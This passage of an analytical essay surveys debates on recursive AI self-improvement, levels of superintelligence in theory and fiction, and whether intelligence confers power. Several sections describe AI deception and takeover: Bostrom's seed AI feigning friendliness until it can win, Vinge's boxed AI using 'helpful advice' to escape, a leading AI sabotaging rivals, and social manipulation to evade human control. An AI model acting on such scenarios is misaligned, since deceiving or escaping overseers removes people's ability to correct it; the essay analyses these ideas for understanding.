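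One mathematical argument rests on Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI would therefore have trouble proving that a successor which reasons as it does can be trusted. This is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that an AI will keep its goals as it rewrites itself, but it does little to slow down an AI or a company that accepts tests instead of proof.

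Yampolskiy reports a result by Matt Mahoney about programs that rewrite themselves repeatedly with no information from outside. Anyone with the first version can recreate the thousandth by running it and counting to a thousand, so the later versions contain hardly more information than the first. The information grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rewrites. Information in this sense isn't the same as ability, though. The rules of chess and a training program fit in a small file, and with enough computing they can produce a player that beats any human. But the result does suggest that an AI cut off from outside information can't learn facts about the world just by thinking, which was part of Sandberg's complaint.

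Yampolskiy's own attempt at an impossibility proof is weaker. He supposes that a program can't solve some problem and then rewrites itself so that it can. Since the rewriting was part of the solution, he argues, the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. This treats what a program could eventually do as something it can do already. People who worry about an intelligence explosion are worried about how fast a program gets from one to the other.

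Physics also sets a firm limit on how much a given amount of matter can compute, though Yampolskiy conceded that we are far from it. Some problems have a best answer that more intelligence can't improve on, as with checkers, which computers have solved. None of these limits is known to be near the human level.

### Improvement without a self

Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, questioned whether self-improvement requires a single mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) points out that AI development is a collection of tasks, such as designing models, preparing data and testing the results, which separate AI systems can take over one at a time. Research then speeds up, and better systems help to build better systems, but none of them rewrites itself or needs any goal beyond its own task. People gain superhuman abilities through many services, including one that develops new services.

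Drexler accepted that automated research could accelerate a great deal. But a chain of services has more places than a single agent where people can inspect the work or stop it, and one slow service delays the rest. One objection is that customers want an agent that can take on a whole project, so a company that combines the services will beat one that keeps them separate.

### Harder ideas and scarce chips

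Sandberg's AGI improves itself mostly by thinking. AI research also requires training models to test ideas, which takes many chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the whole process and lists what could run short. Research might still need human judgement that AI lacks. Good data might become scarce, as might chips for experiments, for training and for running the AIs that do the research.

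Ideas also get harder to find, as Hanson had argued. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies find the same in software and AI, where better algorithms don't make the next ones easy enough to find for progress to speed up by itself. Any runaway would have to come from the additional loop, in which better algorithms make AI systems better at research.

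Whether a shortage of chips would break that loop depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. A million AI researchers might not need more chips if they could design much cleverer small experiments. Otherwise, they would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this substitution is possible, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

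AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of computation, each making up half the cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from 100 to 50.5, and further improvements to that half can reduce it by less than 1%. Progress looks explosive for a while and then stops. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely.

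In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a small, real bottleneck at the company. Once Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing most of the code, human review became the new bottleneck. Anthropic responded by having Claude review code too, so not every bottleneck lasts. A chip shortage can also ease, because more capable AI earns money to buy more chips, but building chip factories and power stations takes much longer than rewriting software.

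### Is AI progress speeding up?

Until recently, people outside the AI companies had few internal figures to test any of this against. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics.

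Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the company's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

OpenAI attributes most of this acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, which counts against reading it as a seed AI reaching its Transcend Point. According to the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years' worth of ordinary human research produced its gains at once. I see no strong reason in the curve itself to favor automation over this backlog as the explanation, and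 the gains from a backlog eventually run out.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the further worry that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but says it is possible.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to his figures, as listed in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Models therefore improved considerably during the flat part of the loss curve, and the sevenfold change exaggerates how much AI as a whole has sped up.

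METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that as of October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not have sustained it. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

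This is the best evidence so far that the loop exists and is having a large effect, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. It also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that would tell them most about whether the speed-up will last. Zvi complains about this second redaction in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### What AI researchers can and cannot yet do

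Two tests of the same skill give very different results. In one, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was reaching 52 times by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

In the other, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that METR let six AI models work from a highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 each. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that human contributors spend working time worth about $2,500 on each 1%.

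Most of the difference probably comes from the starting point, since Anthropic's code had plenty of room for improvement and the speedrun had very little. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. A company's own training code is more like the speedrun than Anthropic's test, because expert engineers have been over it many times. However, stronger models have come out since METR's test, and like a robot with a longer reach, they can find more improvements.

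AI can also run a whole research project if people define it well. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open problem of how well a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

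The ability to choose the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a human researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models to suggest a better next step. A separate Claude that could see how the session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude does not yet match a researcher who is doing well, though it can often help one who has gone wrong.

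Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, thinks tests generally overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in messy real work than forecasts based on benchmarks predict, and that the gap is growing. His argument counts against extrapolating from benchmarks to predict when superintelligence will arrive. It is less of a challenge to METR's finding, since research could go twice as fast even if AI took over only the shorter tasks.

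### Is the loop strong enough to run away?

Even a large speed-up isn't necessarily a runaway. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why using a reproduction number, an idea borrowed from the study of epidemics. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, each gain leads to larger gains in later generations of AI, while below 1 the effects of each gain fade. AI can improve rapidly with a number below 1 if a lot of money and people are being added, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

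Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, which in the toy equation amounts to p being above 1. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents came out. Over ten points, productivity would grow fourfold at 15% but only about 2.4 times at 9%. However, they think the actual figure has been rising.

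The 9% depends on how much AI helps engineers, which nobody knows very precisely. In March 2026 the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Notes* summarises an attempt by Thomas Kwa, of METR, to estimate the effect without relying on people's impressions. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers add eight times as much code a day as before, and concludes under standard economic assumptions that individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

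The estimate also treats AI's abilities as a single number. An AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where it can check its own results, without improving much at work that is harder to check. The self-improvement loop could then keep accelerating while the AI remained mediocre at tasks such as politics or medicine. Epoch AI found a hint of this unevenness in an earlier acceleration, which came as models trained to reason step by step arrived. One of its four measures, based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

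Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), don't think the evidence for any of the bottlenecks is overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. After watching OpenAI's models solve a series of open mathematical problems, Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He concedes that pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. This matters because a proof needs no more chips once it is found, while a new training method needs a series of ever larger tests.

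### How today's laboratories differ from a seed

Some of the seed AI picture has come true. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and each model helps to build the next. But Yudkowsky's 1999 definition described an AI that understands and rewrites its own source code. Claude's abilities lie mostly in an enormous collection of numbers that training produces, and no human or AI can directly edit those numbers to make it generally more intelligent. Instead, agents improve the code, data and experiments that go into training, and then the company trains a successor. This is closer to Good's machine that designs a better machine, and it is slower than an AI rewriting itself would be, because each cycle includes a long and expensive training run.

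People also still set the direction. Anthropic says that it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its successor by itself, and that reaching it is not inevitable.

Many agents and people share the work, much as Drexler expected, but the agents are often copies of the same general-purpose model rather than narrow services. This weakens the protection Sandberg hoped other AIs would provide, because a copy that reviews another copy's work may well miss the same mistakes. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes to its code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. Anthropic also warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. A critical failure in Sandberg's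 game has much the same effect.

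## How far above humans these minds are placed

Writers differ on how far above humans a seed AI that kept improving would end up, and on what "above" means. Some imagine a human mind running very fast, while others imagine a mind that can have thoughts no human could reach in any amount of time.

Vinge drew this distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. In his example, you are confined to a house with little access to outside data by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, so you get a year of thought for every 32 seconds of theirs. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of your time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. He called this kind of mind weakly superhuman because its only advantage is speed, and guessed that it would burn out within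 a few weeks of outside time.

Strong superhumanity would take more than speeding up a mind. Vinge found it hard to say what it would be like, so he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live a thousand years in under nine hours, but Vinge doubted that it would gain any human insight. Cleverly rewiring its mind first might change that. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, in which a mind is only faster, and that the strong kind was the better guide to the future. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem.

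The dog may be a misleading comparison for humans, though, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any procedure that someone can write down, including the program of a better mind, and a dog can't. At one step a second, an answer that requires a trillion simple steps would take about 32,000 years to work out, but the fast prisoner would finish in 12 days of outside time. So a fast enough human could in principle get a better mind's answers, but would need someone to supply the program and might not understand the answers.

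### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, following Bostrom, defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, which is close to Vinge's strong superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields.

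Each form of superintelligence suits different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. Bostrom thought the difference would fade in the long run, because any of the three forms could eventually create the others. That could take a long time. More objected to Yudkowsky that humanity, already a large collective of minds, had not managed to raise anyone to a higher level of intelligence.

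The growth of science gives some idea of what adding minds achieves. In the discussion under the guide, one commenter used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The estimate probably exaggerates the decline, because people judge an advance's significance against whatever else is happening at the time. The commenter blamed bad organisation. Another, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), blamed a shortage of easy experiments. Graphene's discoverers had put a flake on a surface and attached some wires, but a few years later a publishable experiment needed an "insanely hard" sandwich of several layers. Both problems would also limit a collective superintelligence, at least until it found a better way to organise itself.

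Bostrom was confident that machines could far exceed us, partly because of their hardware. Electronic components can be ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster, and their number isn't limited by what fits in a skull. These are good reasons to think machine minds could be faster and larger than ours, but the case that they could be qualitatively smarter rests more on analogy, chiefly with the difference between humans and other animals.

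### The levels of Orion's Arm

The most elaborate scale of minds in fiction belongs to Orion's Arm, a shared far-future setting that its contributors write as an online encyclopedia. M. Alan Kazlev published the original version of its article *Singularity Levels* in December 2001. Humans are below the first level. A second-level mind is as far above a first-level mind as a first-level mind is above humans, and the scale continues up to the sixth level. Another article, *Transapients and Archailects*, roughly estimates how many such minds exist.

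| Level | Typical hardware | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Often a body, sometimes of human size | More than ten trillion |
| 2 | Can appear as an advanced cyborg | Over a billion |
| 3 | A moon-sized computer, or several the size of asteroids | At least several million |
| 4 | Several moon-sized computers, or huge ones the size of Jupiter | At least ten thousand |
| 5 | Several Jupiter-sized computers, plus some built around stars | Perhaps 500 |
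| 6 | Thousands of Jupiter-sized and larger computers | A few dozen |

The setting has many authors, and their figures don't always agree. The introduction to the census gives the fifth level a thousand times as many members as the sixth, which would put the fifth in the tens of thousands.

The levels in Orion's Arm differ in the kind of thinking a mind can do, although the computers also get bigger at each level. The encyclopedia's article on toposophy, the setting's science of minds, describes how a mind adds memory, processors and skills, each of which makes the next addition easier. This familiar loop of self-improvement stalls at a "toposophic barrier", where the mind can go on adding capacity but its thinking gets no better in kind. A mind with the working memory of 15,000 people would not automatically reach the first level. Extra speed would not be enough either, just as a pet insect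 would not understand complex mathematics if its mind ran a thousand times faster, a point Vinge makes using a dog.

Passing a barrier requires building a different kind of mind. In the setting's history, engineers could not upgrade a first-level AI to the second level because its basic structure had reached its limits. They could build a new second-level AI that included the old one's memories, though often little else of the old mind survived. The first hint that this was possible came when an institute designed an AI with a slightly higher barrier than the others. That AI was single-minded and useless, but it showed that the barrier varied between designs. Researchers passed the barrier 25 years later.

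Even within the fiction, nobody knows whether the levels go on forever, or whether everyone who passes a given barrier becomes the same kind of mind. If there are several kinds, the levels form a branching tree in which each choice is irreversible and some branches are dead ends.

### Lem's zones of silence

Orion's Arm credits the idea of the barriers to the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. In Lem's *Golem XIV*, an American supercomputer built to plan wars refuses the job and lectures its makers instead. Its lecture about minds above its own, *Lecture XLIII* (Lem, 1981), first appeared in Polish in August 1981 and is available in English in *Imaginary Magnitude*.

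Golem puts the human brain at zero on its scale and gives animals negative values. It then asks the audience to imagine inflating a human brain like a balloon, so that its IQ rises to 200, 300 and 400, until it enters the first of several "zones of silence". The brain disappears into each zone as a balloon disappears into cloud, and comes out above it with greater powers.

Inside a zone, a mind's old abilities stop working. It is too large to function as the old mind and not yet able to function as the next one. Golem explains that evolution can't cross such a gap because a paralysed animal dies. A mind can cross only if something restructures it from outside. Golem managed this by dividing itself in two, so that one part could rebuild the other.

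When Golem entered the zone, it had no way of knowing whether it would come out again. It claims that no mind below a zone can have a general theory of how to get through it, so every mind that tries risks getting trapped. Golem had set up a routine to revive it if the crossing failed, but later realised that the routine could not have worked. Its predecessor, Golem XIII, took another route through the same zone, climbed higher and got stuck. The engineers diagnosed a "schizophrenic defect". Another machine, Honest Annie, has passed one more zone than Golem, and humans can no longer hear anything from it.

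A successful crossing may still lead to a dead end. Golem compares this to insects, which evolved external skeletons and have since produced an enormous number of species, but could never become anything like a mammal.

Golem admits that it doesn't know why the zones exist. It compares them to Gödel's proof that some mathematical truths can't be reached by step-by-step deduction, but Gödel's theorem concerns what a given formal system can prove and doesn't imply that minds stop working at particular sizes. Golem's one concrete explanation is that the human brain stopped growing because of the limits of protein as a building material, and those limits wouldn't apply to a computer.

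Lem's influence probably reached Orion's Arm through the Extropians. In November 1996, in the mailing-list thread about Vinge's zones, Hal Finney suggested that superintelligences might advance to the limit of one level and then need a fundamental breakthrough to reach the next. Sandberg, who later helped write Orion's Arm's history of its AI gods, replied the next day that this mirrored *Golem XIV*. Orion's Arm is more optimistic than Lem, though. A mind at a barrier stops improving but keeps its mental faculties, and researchers in the setting have reliable methods for crossing barriers that they understand well.

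### What follows from a staircase

A small lead grows on a smooth, accelerating curve. Suppose two AIs follow the toy equation from earlier with p at 1.5, and one starts a year before the other. When the second starts, the first is 11% ahead. Eighteen years later, the first has reached 400 and the second only 100, and a year after that the first goes to infinity. If there is a barrier at 100, the first AI reaches it 18 years after starting and stops, and the second draws level a year later.

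Orion's Arm can have trillions of superhuman minds and no single ruler because intelligence in the setting rises in steps separated by barriers. Minds climb quickly to the top of a step and spend most of their time there, so most are close to a barrier and a whole number describes their level fairly well. Minds on higher steps have not left the others behind for good. If intelligence rose smoothly, one would expect either minds at every level or one mind far above the rest.

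A barrier gives rivals time to catch up, but they may not be able to use it. The leader might spend its year at the barrier sabotaging the AI behind it, or might get past the barrier before its rival arrives. In the setting, for example, an AI called GAIA passed the second barrier so quietly that many took it for merely the most powerful first-level mind.

A pause in AI self-improvement would benefit humans only if the first barrier were near human level. In Orion's Arm, the barrier is far above that level, so the first AIs surpass humans before it stops them.

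It is also hard to tell which step a mind is on. Kazlev concedes that no one can know the exact level of a mind above their own, and that the higher minds tend not to answer when asked. Ordinary scientists can measure a god's hardware and watch some of what it does, but must take much of the rest on trust. The census is uncertain too. *Maximum Toposophic Level* (Boese 2011) lists theories about why nobody has found a seventh level: it may be impossible, the sixth-level minds may have taken a path that leads no higher, or every mind that gets there may go mad. In a paragraph added in 2024, another contributor suggests that the scale itself stops making sense, because minds spread over millions of stars may be too different from each other to share a number.

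The literary scholar Weissert (1992), in *Stanislaw Lem and a Topology of Mind*, found the same difficulty throughout Lem's fiction. Humans fail to communicate with the thinking ocean in *Solaris*, which is far above them, and with the swarm of metal insects in *The Invincible*, which is far below. To describe this, Weissert placed all minds on a single scale of complexity that, like Kazlev's, has fractions between whole levels.

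### Is intelligence a ladder?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He objects to charting intelligence like loudness, with a mouse at the quiet end, a genius further up and AI off the chart. He asks readers to try ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

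He also argued that no design can be best at everything. Machines as a class beat us at running, lifting and cutting, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He therefore expected an explosion of new varieties of mind, some of them better than us in some ways, but no single mind that does everything better. He also asked what evidence there was that human intelligence is not already the maximum.

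Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but rejects his conclusion. It draws a comparison with playing center field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is much better than the blogger at all of them, so it makes sense to call them better players. A reader objected that we know which skills make a center fielder, but not which make up intelligence. Not knowing them makes it harder to show that one mind beats another on every dimension, but it doesn't make the idea meaningless.

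The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks a machine wouldn't need to be better than humans at everything. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, we are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet they survive only because we allow it. Russell also answers a report by AI researchers that called superhuman robots probably impossible. He asks what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain. The same objection applies equally to Kelly's suggestion that we may be at the maximum.

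This seems right. The argument from trade-offs is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes fixed resources. A large data centre can run a chess program, a language model and a weather simulation side by side, and pass each problem to whichever handles it best.

Kelly's more modest claim, that a single number hides most of what matters about a mind, is much harder to dismiss. Orion's Arm concedes it in its toposophy article, which warns that an accurate map of possible minds would need several thousand axes. The setting also includes the "animins", several hundred billion superhuman minds whose intelligence is not analytical and may work by instinct.

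### The uneven abilities of 2026 models

The AI models of 2026 have the kind of profile that Kelly described. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 85 visual puzzles that require looking back at a picture repeatedly. In one puzzle, the solver follows a tangled rope from end to end and reads the labels along it. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%, so even the order of the models depends on the test. Agents that could write their own image-analysis code solved between 24.7% and 50.6%, but often didn't notice when the code had failed.

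AI models are also poor at reading analog clocks. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of its 2026 AI Index, Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test, GPT-5.4, was right 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for humans. These are different models, but the contrast would surprise anyone who thought of intelligence as a single scale. Robots do worse still, succeeding at only 12% of real household tasks, according to an AI Index figure repeated in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

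Researchers often design such tests to find weaknesses, so the tests show where the gaps are, not how capable the models are overall. Gaps can also close. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The organisers found that once a leading model had grasped how a game worked, it was generally about as efficient as a human. They had expected an AI that solved a game to still need far more moves than a person.

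Kelly now describes AI in similar terms. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), on his blog The Technium, he writes that language models greatly exceed humans at reasoning from book knowledge but have a poor sense of the physical world and don't keep learning from their mistakes. He still thinks of intelligence as a compound of several abilities, but he thinks engineers may be able to add the missing ones, and he expects the next sudden jump when somebody solves continuous learning.

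Some of these weaknesses matter much more than others for a seed AI. An AI that can't read a clock could still design a better way to train its successor, but one that forgot the result of every failed experiment would be a poor researcher, however much it had read.

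## What superhuman intelligence is assumed to be able to do

A machine far more intelligent than any person would not necessarily be unstoppable, though most stories about runaway AI assume it would be. A program can't do physical work by thinking, so to overpower people it has to act through machines, money or other people. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument hosted at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists the step from intelligence to power as a separate premise called "Superpower", which states that a superintelligence grown from a seed has the cognitive and physical means to control any resource on Earth, including humans. Without that premise, even a very intelligent and very hostile machine might be no more than a serious nuisance.

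### Four powers and where they come from

Fiction tends to give superhuman machines the same four powers. They can build almost anything quickly, atom by atom (molecular manufacturing), break into any computer system, persuade anyone to do anything, and predict events well enough that their plans don't fail. The TITANs, the superintelligences that devastate Earth in *Eclipse Phase*, have some version of all four. The game's overview of its world and its chapter on the machines, *The TITANs' Legacy*, give enough detail to show where each power comes from.

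| Power | What the TITANs do with it | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | Release swarms of microscopic machines that dissolve bodies or fuse them with nearby objects | The setting's physics: ordinary people already print almost anything from atoms |
| Breaking into computers | Turn people's own devices against them before anyone notices | The setting, which puts everything and everyone online, and a plot in which the defences fail |
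| Persuasion | Akonus, a TITAN with an interest in psychology, probably directs sleeper agents and puppets | The setting's technology: anyone with the right tools can hack a mind or copy it |
| Prediction | Theia, perhaps a merger of systems for forecasting finance, runs a secret build-up of resources | Mostly the plot |

Much of the TITANs' power depends on technology that already exists in the setting. According to Eclipse Phase, this technology puts the means for mass devastation in everyone's hands, so a human terrorist would be dangerous too. The row on persuasion doesn't quite describe persuasion, because a machine that can edit your memories doesn't need to convince you. In a world without atom printers or digital minds, the TITANs would have had to invent both first.

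The game gives exact numbers for the TITANs' weapons. One of their plagues does between 1 and 10 points of damage an hour. Resisting infection usually carries a penalty of 30, and medical nanomachines in the blood reduce that penalty by 10. But the TITANs themselves have no statistics. The rules make them "as potent as the GM needs them to be", where the GM is the gamemaster who runs the story.

This is a sensible rule for a game, since players would treat any number as something to beat. Sandberg's home-made rules did the opposite and required an AGI to gain each level of ability through a dice roll. The rule also means that the game can't show how strong a superintelligence would be, because the TITANs win or stop as the plot requires. They killed or abducted most of the 95% of humanity lost in the war, yet they rarely used nuclear weapons on large cities, sometimes fought each other, and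 left before killing or abducting the rest. The rulebook lists a dozen rumours, several of them about why they left, and the gamemaster decides which are true.

The TITANs need enormous amounts of hardware and can't fit their full intelligence into a body, so they reach the players through puppets and other minions, which the players can fight.

### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom tried to derive the powers instead of assuming them. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same online reading group as the guide to his three forms of superintelligence, summarises the six "cognitive superpowers" that he thought most useful to an AI seeking control of the world:

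- intelligence amplification, to make itself smarter
- strategizing, to reach distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, to win support or get out of human control
- hacking, to acquire hardware and money
- technology research, to create weapons, surveillance or spacecraft
- economic productivity, to pay for everything else

Molecular manufacturing isn't on the list. It would be a product of technology research, which leaves open how long the research takes.

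An AI wouldn't need all six abilities at first, because if it was good enough at AI research, it could give itself the others. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, a seed AI sets off an intelligence explosion, then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and acts openly only once it is confident of winning.

In Bostrom's sense, an AI's ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a superpower in strategy can therefore, by definition, out-plan everyone else put together. Bostrom must still show that a single AI could get so far ahead, which depends on the earlier arguments about fast takeoff. If ten companies have AIs of similar ability, none of those AIs has a superpower, however superhuman they all are.

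Bostrom's best evidence that intelligence brings power is the human species. Our brains are only somewhat better than those of other apes, yet we dominate the planet. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no such power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the right comparison was an elephant and a mouse, since elephants are far more intelligent than mice, yet mice do fine.

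A commenter in the reading group argued that a person of 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern human with the internet. Most of our power came later, as people accumulated knowledge and passed it on. Another replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both can be right, since intelligence let people accumulate the knowledge that produced most of their power. An AI can absorb thousands of years of written knowledge in training, but it doesn't get the factories, laboratories and institutions that hold much of human power that way.

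Institutions can also refuse to cooperate. One member of the group worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it came to own a large part of the world's wealth. Another answered that governments would permanently close the stock markets rather than allow that. This may be too confident, since a careful AI could spread its trades over many accounts. But ownership has value only while other people recognise it.

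### Nanotechnology as a deadline and as a pair of hands

Transhumanists in the 1990s usually assumed that a superhuman AI would gain physical power through molecular nanotechnology. As Drexler had described it, tiny machines called assemblers would place atoms according to a design and could build copies of themselves. If such machines are possible, making a physical object becomes much like copying a file, and an AI that improves at the speed of software can change the physical world at the same speed.

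In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, through war, and that the way to avoid this was to build a seed AI first. He therefore set a target date of 2010, preferably 2005. This was probably how long there was to beat more destructive technologies, he thought, but he did not claim that the AI was likely to be ready by then. Both dates passed without a superintelligence or a nanotechnological war.

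In Yudkowsky's plan, nanotechnology is the AI's first product. He proposed that the project keep a small nanotechnology laboratory in its basement, because an AI that was only somewhat superhuman might have trouble renting one discreetly. He expected a superintelligence with this laboratory to develop full-scale nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. The assemblers would then spread quietly, and probably after a few hours there would be enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. He added that he was not a nanotechnology expert and "could be totally off base".

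The two uses are hard to reconcile. Yudkowsky feared that humans might develop nanotechnology within about ten years, but he expected a superintelligence to do it in days. Even if assemblers are possible, laboratory work would have to go more than a thousand times faster, and much of that work is waiting for experiments to finish. He did not estimate how many experiments would be needed. He also thought that an AI would very probably become intelligent enough to lead the project and to create nanotechnology at almost the same time, so the plan allowed for little time in which an AI was brilliant but unable to manipulate the physical world.

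### Thinkism

Kelly attacked this step in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 essay on The Technium. He quoted a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and, with some help from commercial laboratories, has working nanotechnology about two days later. He then asked what would happen the next day if such an AI appeared in 2045, and answered "not much".

Kelly thought the scenario confused intelligence with work. He argued that nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading everything biologists have published and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also objected that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and that a faster mind can't speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulation can run faster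 than life, but someone has to test it against real cells at the cells' pace. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he added experience and creativity to the things that intelligence can't replace.

He disputed the claim that discoveries would arrive within a day or a year of the first superhuman AI. He did not deny that AI would speed up science, and he hoped it would do so significantly.

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, first argues that people often have all the evidence they need and still miss the conclusion. The Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. A better mind might find many such missed opportunities in the existing literature. The essay also describes an experiment in which half of the respondents recognised a portrait of Napoleon only six pixels by seven. This example supports Kelly's position as much as it weakens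 it, because people can recognise the portrait only if they already know what Napoleon looked like.

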